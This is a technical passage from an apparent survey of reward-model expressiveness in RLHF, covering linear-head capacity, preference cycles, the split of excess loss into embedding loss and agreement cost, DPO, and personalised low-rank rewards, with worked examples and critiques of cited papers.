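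When $N$ is no larger than $d$, this equals $2^N$, so the head can fit any set of choices. When $N = 2d$, the sum covers half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients, so the head can fit exactly half of the possible sets of choices. For $d = 2$ and four comparisons, that is 8 out of 16.

For $d = 4{,}096$, the head can fit half of the possible sets of choices at 8,192 comparisons. The share drops abruptly around that point, from more than 99.99% at 7,800 comparisons to less than 0.01% at 8,600.

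### Comparisons that share responses

Rankings violate the theorem's assumption. If labelers compare A with B, B with C and A with C, the three difference vectors can't be independent, because

$$(h_A - h_B) + (h_B - h_C) = h_A - h_C$$

In three or more dimensions, the formula allows all eight sets of choices among three responses, but the head can fit only the six that rank the responses consistently. Ten responses give 45 comparisons and about 35 trillion sets of choices, and a head of any dimension can fit at most 3,628,800 of them. For ten responses in three dimensions, the formula gives 1,982 sets, but the correct count is 1,742. Jamieson and Nowak point out this dependence among comparisons in their own setting, where it invalidates many standard analyses.

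Typical reward-model data avoid this problem because their comparisons share no responses. For rankings like InstructGPT's, it makes more sense to count independent differences than comparisons. The 36 comparisons in a ranking of nine responses involve only eight independent difference vectors. If the embeddings are otherwise in general position, a head with $d = 4{,}096$ can therefore fit any rankings for 512 such prompts. Those rankings contain 18,432 comparisons, more than twice the 8,192 the formula gives. The head can fit that many because comparisons from a ranking are never cyclic.

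Cycles and dimension limits are cases of the same condition. By Gordan's theorem, a standard result on linear inequalities, no $w$ fits a dataset if and only if some combination of its $z$ vectors, with nonnegative weights that aren't all zero, sums to zero. For a cycle, the vectors $h_A - h_B$, $h_B - h_C$ and $h_C - h_A$ sum to zero under every embedding. Other combinations, such as the one for the brief and detailed answers, sum to zero only under particular embeddings, so a better embedding removes them.

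Real datasets are much larger than these guarantees cover. With four responses per prompt, the guarantee covers 1,365 prompts, and InstructGPT's reward-model data had 33,000. But people's choices aren't arbitrary. If one direction in the embedding corresponds to accuracy and people choose the more accurate answer, a single $w$ fits a million comparisons as easily as ten. And since labelers often disagree, a head that reproduced every label would also reproduce a lot of noise. A head loses the capacity to memorise arbitrary labels at $2d$ comparisons, but it can still represent people's preferences well with far more data than that.

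### Frozen embeddings

The limit applies most directly when developers freeze the network and train only the head. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case, partly because earlier reward models with a frozen network had performed competitively. With the network frozen, a small training step on one comparison changes the score of any other response in proportion to the dot product of that response's embedding with $z$, so the comparison affects other responses' scores only through the embeddings.

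If some $w$ fits all the training comparisons, gradient descent turns the weights toward the max-margin direction, which maximizes the smallest value of $w \cdot z$ over those comparisons for a fixed length of $w$. Razin and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting with one-token responses, that the trained model ranks a new pair correctly whenever this direction does.

They also tested the max-margin direction on a simple task, in which the chosen responses agree with a statement and the rejected ones disagree. On paraphrases not seen in training, it ranked every pair correctly for instruction-tuned models and about 97% of pairs for base models. A single direction was clearly enough for this task, but it used only four hand-written responses of each kind, so the results are little evidence about harder preferences.

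### A short list of features

Another way to fix the embedding is to replace it with a list of features that people or language models score. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built such a reward from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. They turned the document into 329 rubric items, each describing one behaviour, such as overstating certainty, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each response on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. Here $d$ is 89, so the reward can produce any order of 90 responses whose scores are in general position. For 178 comparisons in general position, it can match only half of the possible sets of outcomes.

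Gaebler and colleagues avoid the problem of the medium-length answer by scoring excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback as separate items. On a single scale from harsh to soft, balanced feedback would lie between the extremes, and no weight could rank it first. With two items, the harsh response scores (1, 0), the soft one (0, 1) and the balanced one (0, 0). These points are affinely independent, so a linear head can produce all six orderings, and negative weights on both items rank the balanced response first.

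They then changed selected weights by hand, picked the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt and fine-tuned a model on those. As in Cover's count, the weights vary while the features stay fixed, so no reweighting can pick a candidate whose scores lie inside the convex hull of the others' scores. This can happen even with 89 items and a small pool, because many items don't apply to a given prompt, and items that give every candidate the same score add no useful dimension.

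On prompts that set helpfulness against harm, the rubric-based rewards fitted with two of the three base models agreed with established neural reward models about as often as the neural models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for the third base model and on the other evaluations.

The restricted features also had a benefit. When the researchers added gender stereotypes to the preference labels for job recommendations, neural reward models passed most of the bias on to the models trained with them, while rubric-based ones passed on little. The reason is what the 89 rubric items measure, not how few there are. One item covers treating people differently by gender, but none covers which gender benefits, so the scores leave out the information that the bias depends on. Gaebler and colleagues note that the bias could still get in through other items that correlate with it.

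### Many annotators, one embedding

The limit also matters when a system uses one embedding for all annotators but gives each annotator a separate weight vector. Every annotator's ranking must then come from a linear weighting of the same embedded points. With $d = 1$, the system can produce only two rankings, one the reverse of the other.

Developers don't need many dimensions if they can choose the embedding to suit the annotators. *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms* (Zeitlin and Coupette, 2025) proves that, when responses are ranked by distance, $d$ dimensions can represent any rankings of $n$ responses by $k$ annotators if $d$ is at least the smaller of $k$ and $n-1$. That many dimensions are also enough for linear heads. With $k$ dimensions, each coordinate can hold one annotator's scores, and with $n-1$, the embedding can let a linear head produce every ordering of the responses.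 Once the embedding is fixed, a new annotator's ranking can be represented only if the embedding already allows it.

Ohsaka and Togashi measured something similar in recommender systems, with users in place of annotators. They fitted models of various dimensions to data on films, songs and product reviews. Models with few dimensions recommended mostly popular items. Some pairs of models had almost the same accuracy but differed substantially in how much of the catalogue they recommended. A model can therefore lose less common rankings with little change in its average accuracy.

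### A test in document retrieval

The best-known experiment on embedding dimension comes from document search. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025), Weller, Boratko and colleagues consider systems that compute one vector for each query and one for each document, then rank the documents by dot product. Each query vector acts as a linear head on a fixed set of document embeddings.

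A retrieval task can be written as a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, with +1 where the document is relevant and −1 where it isn't. The table's sign-rank is the lowest rank of any matrix whose entries have the same signs. Weller and colleagues show that the smallest $d$ that lets $d$-dimensional embeddings rank every query's relevant documents above the rest is either the sign-rank or one less. Sign-rank can be arbitrarily high, so for every $d$ there is a task that $d$ dimensions can't handle.

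To see where this happens in practice, they dropped the language model and adjusted the vectors directly by gradient descent. Each pair of documents had a query for which that pair was relevant. For each $d$, they added documents until the optimiser failed. Extrapolating from these much smaller experiments with a cubic curve puts the failure point at about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

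Weller and colleagues take the failure point as a ceiling for every embedding model, but for this task exact geometry allows far more. Give each document a different number $t$ and the embedding $(t, t^2, t^3, t^4)$. For a query whose relevant documents have numbers $a$ and $b$, the score

$$-(t-a)^2(t-b)^2$$

is zero for those two documents and negative for all others. Multiplied out, it is a weighted sum of the four coordinates plus a constant. Four dimensions are therefore enough for any number of documents. The catch is that neighbouring documents get nearly equal scores. What the experiment measured is how many documents an optimiser can separate by a usable margin. Margins matter for reward models too, because a predicted preference of 90% takes a score gap of 2.2, and tiny differences between embeddings can produce such a gap only with very large weights.

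Weller and colleagues also built LIMIT, a test set for real retrieval models. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing what a person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct documents. Leading embedding models, with up to 4,096 dimensions, struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 documents, the best models found fewer than 60% of the correct documents in their top two results.

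Directly optimised vectors solved the small version with 12 dimensions, so too few dimensions can't explain the failure there. Training on similar examples barely helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 documents and the queries together, answered every query correctly.

That last result is the most relevant to reward models, because a reward model also takes the prompt and the response together as input. A retrieval system computes a document's vector before it receives the query, so it has to use the same vector for every query. A reward model computes a new embedding for each combination of prompt and response, and that embedding can record whether the response suits the prompt. LIMIT is more like using one frozen embedding for many annotators.

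### Trained networks and nonlinear heads

Ordinary reward-model training changes the whole network, so the counts above no longer limit what the model can represent. Training can move the 200-word answer off the line between the other two, or give brief and detailed answers different directions depending on the prompt. In principle even $d = 1$ would be enough, because the network could compute the final score and store it in the only coordinate. What the model learns then depends on the network and the training data. Razin and colleagues trained their reward models this way in their main experiments.

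A nonlinear head has a similar effect on a frozen embedding. If one coordinate records length, a small neural network can compute a score that peaks at 200 words. With enough units, it can assign any scores to a finite set of responses with distinct embeddings. But there are also more ways for such a head to fit the training comparisons and still rank new responses badly, because it is not limited to the small set of orders that made Jamieson and Nowak's rankings easy to learn.

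The limit applies again if developers later freeze the trained network and refit only a linear head to new feedback. The new head can produce only the orderings that the old embeddings allow, and training shaped those embeddings to fit the earlier preferences.

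## What is lost when an embedding merges responses

An embedding merges two responses when it gives both the same vector, so they always get the same score. Suppose the embedding is a checklist that records only whether an answer is correct and whether it is polite. Two correct and polite answers then tie, even if 90% of people prefer the clearer one. The model must also make the same prediction for both against any third answer.

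### How often embeddings merge responses

Language models almost never give two different texts the same embedding. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for decoder-only transformers, the usual kind of language model. Two texts can share a final-token vector only at certain exceptional settings of the weights, and random initialisation followed by gradient descent has zero probability of reaching one. The paper also compares the vectors of 100,000 texts and finds no match among about 5 billion pairs. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest vectors were 0.62 apart. A harder test on two small models appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten texts with the closest vectors, and found no match among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

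A reward model that uses the full embedding therefore merges no responses, although it needs large weights to separate very close embeddings. Exact merging is more likely when a developer replaces the embedding with a few coarse features. For instance, the rubric-based rewards of Gaebler and colleagues merge two responses that get the same score on every item.

### Embedding loss and agreement cost

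Dong and colleagues measure what merging costs. They draw a prompt $x$ at random and then draw two responses, $y$ and $y'$, independently from the same distribution. Their result uses these quantities:

- $p$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$.
- $q$ is the average of $p$ over all pairs of responses that have the same two embeddings as $y$ and $y'$. If the embedding merges nothing, $q = p$.
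- $r$ is any reward that depends on a response only through its embedding, and $\Delta r$ is the score of $y$ minus the score of $y'$.
- $L(r)$ is the expected cross-entropy loss of that reward, and $L^*$ is the loss of a model that predicts $p$ exactly, which is the lowest possible.
- $D(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It gives the extra loss from predicting $q$ when the true probability is $p$, in units called nats.

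The excess loss then splits exactly into two parts:

$$L(r) - L^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(p \,\|\, q)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(q \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

The split is exact because the model has to make one prediction for all the pairs that share the same two embeddings. The best single prediction is the group's average share, $q$, which still gives a loss of $D(p \,\|\, q)$ on each pair. This is the embedding loss. If the averaged preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the scores can't produce $q$, and the extra loss is the agreement cost.

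This argument also applies outside reward models. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove a similar identity for every proper loss, meaning one that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting the true probability. Squared error is another example. *Beyond calibration* (2022) uses "grouping loss" for what a classifier loses when it gives the same prediction to cases with different true probabilities.

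A calibration check doesn't detect grouping loss, because it only tests whether events with a predicted probability of 73% happen 73% of the time. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give the example of a model that predicts 50% for every case, when half of the cases have a true probability of 90% and the other half 10%. The model is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the two kinds of case apart. A reward model could likewise pass a calibration check while its embedding hides strong preferences. Adjusting its predictions afterwards wouldn't help, since that can't separate responses the embedding has merged.

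### The same loss under two names

In the cycle that Dong and colleagues use, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. We assume the three responses are equally likely.

If the embedding separates all three, then $q = p$ and the embedding loss is zero. The best scores are equal, by symmetry, so the model predicts 50% for each pair. The agreement cost on each pair of different responses is

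$$D(2/3 \,\|\, 1/2) = \tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.057 \text{ nats}$$

Now suppose the embedding merges A and B. A beats C one time in three and B beats C two times in three, so the merged pair's average share against C is 1/2. The average share between A and B is also 1/2, because they have the same embedding. Equal scores match these averages exactly, so the agreement cost is zero. The embedding loss is $D(2/3 \,\|\, 1/2)$ on every pair, which is again about 0.057 nats.

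Merging A and B removes the cycle from the averaged preferences but doesn't improve any prediction. With or without the merge, the model predicts 50% for every pair and has the same excess loss. A low agreement cost can therefore mean either that people's preferences fit a score or that the embedding has averaged out the preferences that don't.

### A lower bound from cycles

Dong and colleagues also prove that cycles in the averaged preferences force a minimum agreement cost. Draw three responses independently and let $C$ be the cycle sum of the log-odds of $q$ around them. Then

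$$\text{agreement cost} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{18}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa\, C^2\big]$$

The factor $\kappa$ comes from restricting which rewards the bound covers. For each pair of responses, the reward's predicted probability must lie between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, where $0 < \eta \le 1/2$ and $\eta$ may differ between pairs. The averaged share $q$ must lie in the same range. For three responses, $\kappa$ is the smallest value of $\eta(1-\eta)$ among their three pairs.

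The factor of 1/18 comes from combining two bounds. Score differences cancel around a loop, so the model's three errors in log-odds must add up to $C$, and their mean square is at least $C^2/9$. Within the allowed range of predictions, an error of size $t$ in log-odds adds at least $\kappa t^2/2$ nats to the loss, so the average added loss is at least $\kappa C^2/18$.

For the cycle at 2/3, with an embedding that separates the responses, $C$ is $3 \ln 2$, or 2.08. The largest possible $\eta$ is 1/3, which gives $\kappa = 2/9$. Three independent draws produce three different responses with probability 2/9, so the bound is 0.012 nats. The true excess loss, averaged over independent draws of two responses, is 0.038 nats. This average includes the third of pairs that contain the same response twice, for which the excess loss is zero.

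A second bound uses cycles in people's actual preferences. Let $e$ be the average of $(p-q)^2$, which measures how much the embedding blurs. Choose a margin $\delta$ below 1/4, and let $\ell$ be the log-odds of $1/2 + \delta$. Then

$$L(r) - L^* \;\ge\; 2e + \frac{\ell^2}{2}\left(P - \frac{3e}{\delta^2}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the lowest value, over all embedding sizes, of the $\kappa$-weighted probability that three random responses form a cycle in which every preference is at least $1/2 + 2\delta$. As the embedding becomes finer, $e$ shrinks and the bound approaches $\ell^2 P/2$. This limit depends on people's preferences, and no embedding can remove it.

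To estimate $e$, Dong and colleagues assume that each annotator's utility changes only gradually as the text changes. If the embedding merges only responses within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, $e$ is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^{2\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and is larger for smoother utilities. The assumption fits language poorly because inserting "not" changes a response very little by edit distance but can reverse its meaning. The constant of proportionality may therefore have to be very large.

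### Whether more dimensions can hurt

Dong and colleagues conclude that a larger embedding reduces the embedding loss but exposes more cycles, so the best size should be intermediate and depend on the dataset.

The second bound doesn't establish this. Because $\ell$ is always at least $4\delta$, the bound subtracts at least $24e$ and adds back only $2e$, so it rises as the embedding becomes finer. But a lower bound can rise while the loss stays the same or falls. For the cycle at 2/3 with $\delta = 1/12$, the bound is 0.003 when the embedding separates A and B, and −0.41, which is uninformative, when it merges them. The lowest achievable excess loss is 0.038 in both cases.

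If each embedding keeps the coordinates of the smaller one and adds another, the lowest achievable loss can't rise, and it may fall. The head can still compute any reward it could compute from $d$ coordinates, with the same loss, by ignoring the new one. A linear head does this by giving the new coordinate a weight of zero.

Dong and colleagues observe that the two parts of the loss move in opposite directions. Suppose we add a coordinate but keep the old reward. The averaged shares change from $q_d$ to $q_{d+1}$, and the embedding loss falls by the average of $D(q_{d+1} \,\|\, q_d)$. The agreement cost of the old reward rises by the same amount, by an identity that Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove for nested levels of information. Refitting the scores can then lower the agreement cost but not raise it. So the agreement cost may grow with $d$, but never by more than the embedding loss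 falls.

Suppose three responses, A, B and C, are equally likely, 90% of people prefer A to B, and people are evenly split between C and each of the others. The first coordinate of the embedding separates A from B and C, and the second separates B from C. The table gives the loss in nats per pair of different responses, using the best scores for each embedding.

| Coordinates | What the embedding merges | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
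|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B and C | 0.123 | 0 | 0.123 |
| 1 | B and C | 0.068 | 0 | 0.068 |
| 2 | nothing | 0 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

The agreement cost appears only at the last step, where the total still falls.

The restriction on rewards can reverse this result. When $\eta$ takes its largest permitted value, no prediction may be more lopsided than the averaged share for the same pair. With two coordinates, A and B must then each tie with C, because people split evenly on both pairs. A therefore ties with B, although 90% of people prefer A, and the total rises back to 0.123. The restricted totals for the three embeddings are 0.123, 0.068 and 0.123, so an intermediate dimension is best. This happens only because the restriction rules out, at two coordinates, the reward that was best at one.

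Limited data can also make a smaller embedding better, even if no one's preferences are cyclic. Sun and colleagues assume that a true reward exists and is a smooth function of a fixed $d$-dimensional embedding, and they bound the error of a neural-network head trained on $n$ comparisons. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound shrinks like $n^{-s/(s+d)}$, where $s$ measures smoothness. With $s = 2$, halving this factor takes four times as many comparisons at $d = 2$ and 32 times as many at $d = 8$. This worst-case bound is too weak to be useful at $d = 4{,}096$, so reward models that work must be benefiting from simpler structure in people's preferences. Still, it shows how loss on new comparisons could be lowest at an intermediate dimension.

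### Experiments on jokes, sushi and chat responses

Dong and colleagues measured both parts of the loss on synthetic data and three real datasets. In the synthetic data, several types of annotator choose among a finite set of items. Each type follows its own Bradley-Terry model, with utilities that combine a common ranking, a component that produces cycles when the types are pooled, and random noise. The embedding keeps the first $d$ digits of a binary code, so each larger embedding contains the smaller ones.

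The real datasets are Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (judgments of responses in multi-turn chats). For Jester and Sushi, the researchers converted the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences. They embedded the items with a pretrained sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and repeated the Jester and Sushi experiments with another, all-mpnet-base-v2. MT-Bench is the closest of the three to reward-model data.

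Dong and colleagues' curves show the embedding loss falling and the agreement cost rising on every dataset as the dimension increased. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, though for MT-Bench they say only that this may be the case.

If the embeddings are nested, fully fitted scores could not produce such a minimum. The restriction on rewards doesn't cause it, because the fitting procedure gives each group of merged items one free score and puts no limit on the predictions. Ordinary overfitting is also a poor explanation, because the researchers fitted and evaluated the scores for the real data on the same full dataset, and the nesting argument applies to any fixed table of preferences, however noisy. The synthetic results are Monte Carlo estimates, so random error could account for small bumps there.

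Incomplete fitting is a more likely cause. Dong and colleagues fitted the scores by gradient descent with a decaying learning rate that started at 0.05. If the loss is an average over pairs and there are $G$ groups, each score affects only about $2/G$ of the pairs, so one step moves it by at most $0.1/G$, or 0.001 for 100 groups. If every score starts at zero, the model initially predicts 50% for every pair, and the total loss is the same at every dimension. Coarse embeddings then approach their best scores faster than fine ones, so stopping too early would leave the lowest total loss at an intermediate dimension.

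Another possibility is that the groups for the sentence encoders weren't nested. A simple experiment could separate the two explanations by using nested groups and starting the fit at each dimension from the scores found at the previous one, with every new group given the score of the group it came from. The total loss would then start where the previous fit ended, and small enough gradient steps couldn't increase it. Any minimum that remained would need a different explanation.

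### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy still defines an implicit reward for each response, equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. DPO applies the logistic function to differences in this reward, as Bradley-Terry does, so it can't represent cycles either.

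A language model generates text one token at a time, so the implicit reward is a sum with one term for each token. Dong and colleagues replace the single embedding with a sequence of feature vectors, one for each token. Two responses merge only if their whole sequences of feature vectors match. The excess loss still splits into embedding loss and agreement cost.

Their lower bound for DPO mistakenly puts the embedding loss at $8e$ or more, whereas the bound for reward models is $2e$. In the cycle at 2/3, merging gives $(p-q)^2 = 1/36$ on each pair, so the DPO bound would require a loss of at least 0.22 nats, but the actual loss is 0.057. The correct factor is 2, which gives a bound of 0.056.

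They also show that writing the reward as a sum over tokens does not reduce agreement any further, provided the feature sequences reveal where any two responses start to differ. This condition implies that different responses always have different feature sequences, so the result applies only when the embedding loss is zero.

In the DPO experiments, the total loss can rise with dimension because Dong and colleagues kept the policy fixed at every dimension and averaged its implicit rewards within each group, instead of fitting new ones. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, but the policy's implicit rewards differ by 4, which predicts 98%. The loss is then 0.51 nats if the responses stay separate and 0.11 nats if they are merged. Merging helps here because the fixed reward is overconfident. Refitting the reward gap to 1 would remove the loss.

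### Training the embedding and reward together

So far the embedding has stayed fixed while the scores were fitted, but in practice developers usually train both at once. Dong and colleagues use a model of repeated training to argue that this need not find a good balance between the two parts of the loss. Each round fits the reward $r$ to the current distribution of responses, then multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. High-scoring responses become more common, and the next round uses the new distribution.

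With the embedding held fixed, this re-weighting changes $e$ by exactly the covariance between a pair's squared error, $(p-q)^2$, and the factor by which the pair's probability grows. If the embedding blurs preferences most among high-scoring responses, re-weighting makes those pairs more common and $e$ increases. The probability of drawing a cycle changes according to a similar covariance. Fitting the reward doesn't control the sign of either covariance, so both $e$ and the probability of drawing a cycle can grow. The formula doesn't account for retraining the embedding, which could reduce $e$ again.

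Dong and colleagues also prove that the process can settle only when every response that still occurs has the same score. If two equally likely responses score 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$, the first has a probability of 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. Dong and colleagues call the settled state degenerate because the reward no longer ranks the responses. But a policy that had learned to always give the best response would also be in this state, so reaching it isn't necessarily a failure.

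A synthetic experiment ran for ten rounds, starting from an embedding that merges all responses. The total excess loss and the embedding loss both grew, while the agreement cost rose at some dimensions and fell at others.

These results depend on re-weighting the latest distribution every round. Training a reward model once on a fixed set of comparisons does not do this. Standard RLHF also penalises the policy for drifting from a fixed starting model, so even if developers repeat the training, the policy can settle while responses still have different scores. The model of Dong and colleagues fits better when each round starts from the previous round's policy and no penalty keeps it close to the original one.

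## Preferences that depend on the annotator, the situation or the other options

A reward model's score $r(x, y)$ depends only on the prompt and one response, but people's choices can also depend on who is choosing and why, which features stand out when two particular responses are compared, and which other responses are available. The table shows how far one score per response can express each kind of dependence.

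| What the choice depends on | Can $r(x, y)$ express it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Yes | The prompt is an input, and people only compare responses to the same prompt. |
| The annotator, or a purpose that the prompt leaves out | For one annotator or purpose at a time, but often not for all of them pooled | Pooling averages probabilities, and an average of Bradley-Terry tables is usually not a Bradley-Terry table. |
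| The features that stand out in a particular pair | Usually not | A's score would have to change with the response it is compared with. |
| The other options on offer | Only if they leave the odds between any two responses unchanged | The score doesn't depend on the set of options. |

### Annotators who disagree

Annotators often have to guess what a prompt leaves out. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues give the example of a medical question in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), where the better answer may depend on whether the user is a doctor. They put typical agreement between annotators at about 65%. If one annotator imagines a doctor and another imagines a patient, this affects the pooled data in the same way as a difference in taste.

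Suppose again that three equal groups of annotators rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, but that each group now follows a Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 1 between neighbouring responses.

| Group | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Probability of preferring A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| B-C-A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 12% |
| C-A-B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 73% |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 53% |

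By symmetry, 53% also prefer B to C, and 53% prefer C to A, so the pooled preferences form a cycle. With gaps of 3 instead of 1, each majority is 64%, and it approaches the earlier 2/3 as the gaps grow.

The average scores are equal, so a reward that averaged people's scores would tie the three responses. Pooling the labels averages the probabilities instead. Because the logistic curve flattens out, one group's gap of 2 in favour of B moves the average probability less than the other two groups' gaps of 1 in favour of A do together.

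Even two groups with opposite rankings can produce a cycle if they differ in size and in strength of preference. If a third of annotators give A, B and C scores of 8, 4 and 0, while the other two thirds give them 0, 0.8 and 1.6, then 53% prefer A to B and 53% prefer B to C, but 55% prefer C to A. The minority wins the first two comparisons because it is nearly certain and the majority has only a mild preference. When A is compared with C, the minority can hardly become more certain, but the majority's preference rises from 69% to 83%, which is enough for the majority to win. Two groups of equal size can't produce a cycle, because the pooled majority always agrees with the sum of the two groups' scores.

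Pitis and colleagues define the ideal reward as the average score over all the purposes a user might have. In the example with two groups, this reward would rank A first, although two thirds of annotators put it last. The target of Bradley-Terry training on pooled labels is instead a ranking by average win rate.

### Personal rewards from a few shared ones

If the dataset records who made each label, a model can give each person their own reward. Learning each one from scratch would take far too many labels, so several methods use a product of two vectors:

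$$r_i(x, y) = u_i \cdot v(x, y)$$

The network computes $v(x, y)$, a list of $m$ numbers that is the same for everyone. Each number is a basis reward, and person $i$ has $m$ weights, $u_i$, that combine the basis rewards into a personal reward. A table of everyone's scores for every response therefore has rank at most $m$.

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) freeze the 4,096-number embedding of an existing reward model and learn a matrix that reduces it to $m$ basis rewards. They learn each person's weights on these rewards at the same time. For a new person, they keep the basis fixed and fit only the weights. They try values of $m$ from 2 to 50 and keep the one that works best on held-out comparisons.

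A small $m$ rules out some combinations of people, as a small $d$ does when annotators share one embedding. With $m = 2$ and unrestricted weights, the model can represent groups with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B together, because some choice of weights produces each possible order of three vectors at the corners of a triangle.

LoRe needs $m = 3$ for these groups because it requires each person's weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1. With two basis rewards, each person therefore has only one free weight, between 0 and 1. As this weight increases, the difference in reward between any two responses changes sign at most once, so the group with the middle weight must agree with at least one other group on every pair. Two basis rewards can't represent these groups, since each group disagrees with both others on one pair. For example, only the A-B-C group prefers A to C.

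The same restriction means that if every basis reward favours one response over another, so does every person whom the model can represent.

The table compares LoRe with a single Bradley-Terry score trained on the same frozen embeddings. Accuracy is the share of choices predicted correctly for people not in the training data.

| Dataset | Labels per person in training | Labels per new person | One shared score | LoRe |
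|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users, most diverse setting) | 45 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 150 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM (chats with people in 75 countries) | about 4 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM result is weak evidence about people, because each simulated user's reward is a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, which is the form LoRe assumes. The gain is small on the Reddit labels, which come from real annotators. The ten-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for four labels per person. PRISM participants held their own conversations, so the personal weights may partly reflect the topics people chose rather than their tastes.

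Bose and colleagues describe two versions of an earlier method, PAL. One uses a product like LoRe's, and the other gives each person an ideal point and scores responses by their distance from it. Each ideal point is a weighted average of a few shared prototypes. On PRISM, PAL did as well as LoRe for people in the training data, at 70.8%. For new people it reached only 59.0%, which was lower than the result for a single score shared by everyone.

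In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) use the same product to model how language models judge one another's responses against a written list of values. Each model has one vector for how it judges and another for how it responds. They chose the dimension with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons. This was often $N$, the number of models, but two dimensions did almost as well.

In one experiment, Chang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku play 20 historical figures who judged one another's kindness. $N$ dimensions are enough for any $N$ judges, so the low-rank form restricts the model only when there are fewer dimensions than judges. Two dimensions were nearly enough for these 20, which suggests that they disagreed in only a few ways. In the two-dimensional fit, every judge had positive weights on both coordinates, so a figure with higher values on both ranked higher for every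 judge. The judges could disagree only about how to trade one coordinate against the other.

### Features that stand out in a pair

Personal rewards don't help when one person's choices form a cycle. This can happen if people compare two options only on the features that differ most. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, turn this idea into a variant of Bradley-Terry. Each item has a list of known features, and each feature has one weight. For each pair, a rule selects some features, and the log-odds are the weighted sum of the differences on those features alone. Their main rule selects the $t$ features with the largest differences.

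The following three responses produce a cycle when $t = 1$ and every feature has a weight of 1/3.

| | Worked examples | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **C** | 0 | 4 | 0 |

- A and B differ most in worked examples, so 73% prefer A.
- B and C differ most in warmth, so 73% prefer B.
- C and A differ most in brevity, so 79% prefer C.

If the annotator weighed every feature in each comparison, A would score 2, B 1.67 and C 1.33, and there would be no cycle. Bower and Balzano treat this full-feature ranking as the true one and the cycle as a distortion caused by showing two items at a time. When $t$ equals the number of features, their model is Bradley-Terry with a linear head.

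They tested the model on judgments of how compact US legislative districts look. In one trio, everyone judged A more compact than B and 67% judged B more compact than C, but only 70% judged A more compact than C, which violates strong stochastic transitivity. A differs visibly from both B and C in how irregular its shape is, while B and C look alike, so people have to weigh many features to separate them. Of the 48 cases in the training data where transitivity could be tested, 17 violated the strong version, but none was a cycle.

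The researchers fitted the salient-feature model to 5,150 pairwise choices and compared its ranking with people's rankings of larger groups of districts. The model beat the linear Bradley-Terry model on six of seven test sets. However, a small neural network that gives each district a single score beat the linear model on all seven, so part of the gain probably comes from a more flexible score rather than from context. On comparisons of shoes, the salient-feature model did no better than the linear one.

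The rule would be hard to apply to a reward model because it needs features with fixed meanings. Rotating an embedding's coordinates and the weights together leaves a linear head's scores unchanged but can change which coordinates differ most between two responses.

### Limited attention

An important difference between two responses may also go unnoticed, such as a subtle factual error in a fluent answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models annotators who have limited attention to spend on each comparison. The log-odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ are

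$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}(R_i - R_j)$$

Here $R$ is the reward the annotator would assign after careful thought. The attention $\beta_{ij} \ge 0$ measures how strongly the difference in reward affects the annotator's choice. The default $\eta_{ij}$ covers influences unrelated to that difference, such as the order in which the responses appear.

A single score can reproduce such data if and only if they pass the cycle-sum test. The data pass if attention is equal on every pair and there are no defaults, because attention then only rescales the reward. They also pass if attention is equal and some responses, such as those in a familiar format, get a constant bonus. The fitted score then includes the bonus, and the fit provides no way to detect it.

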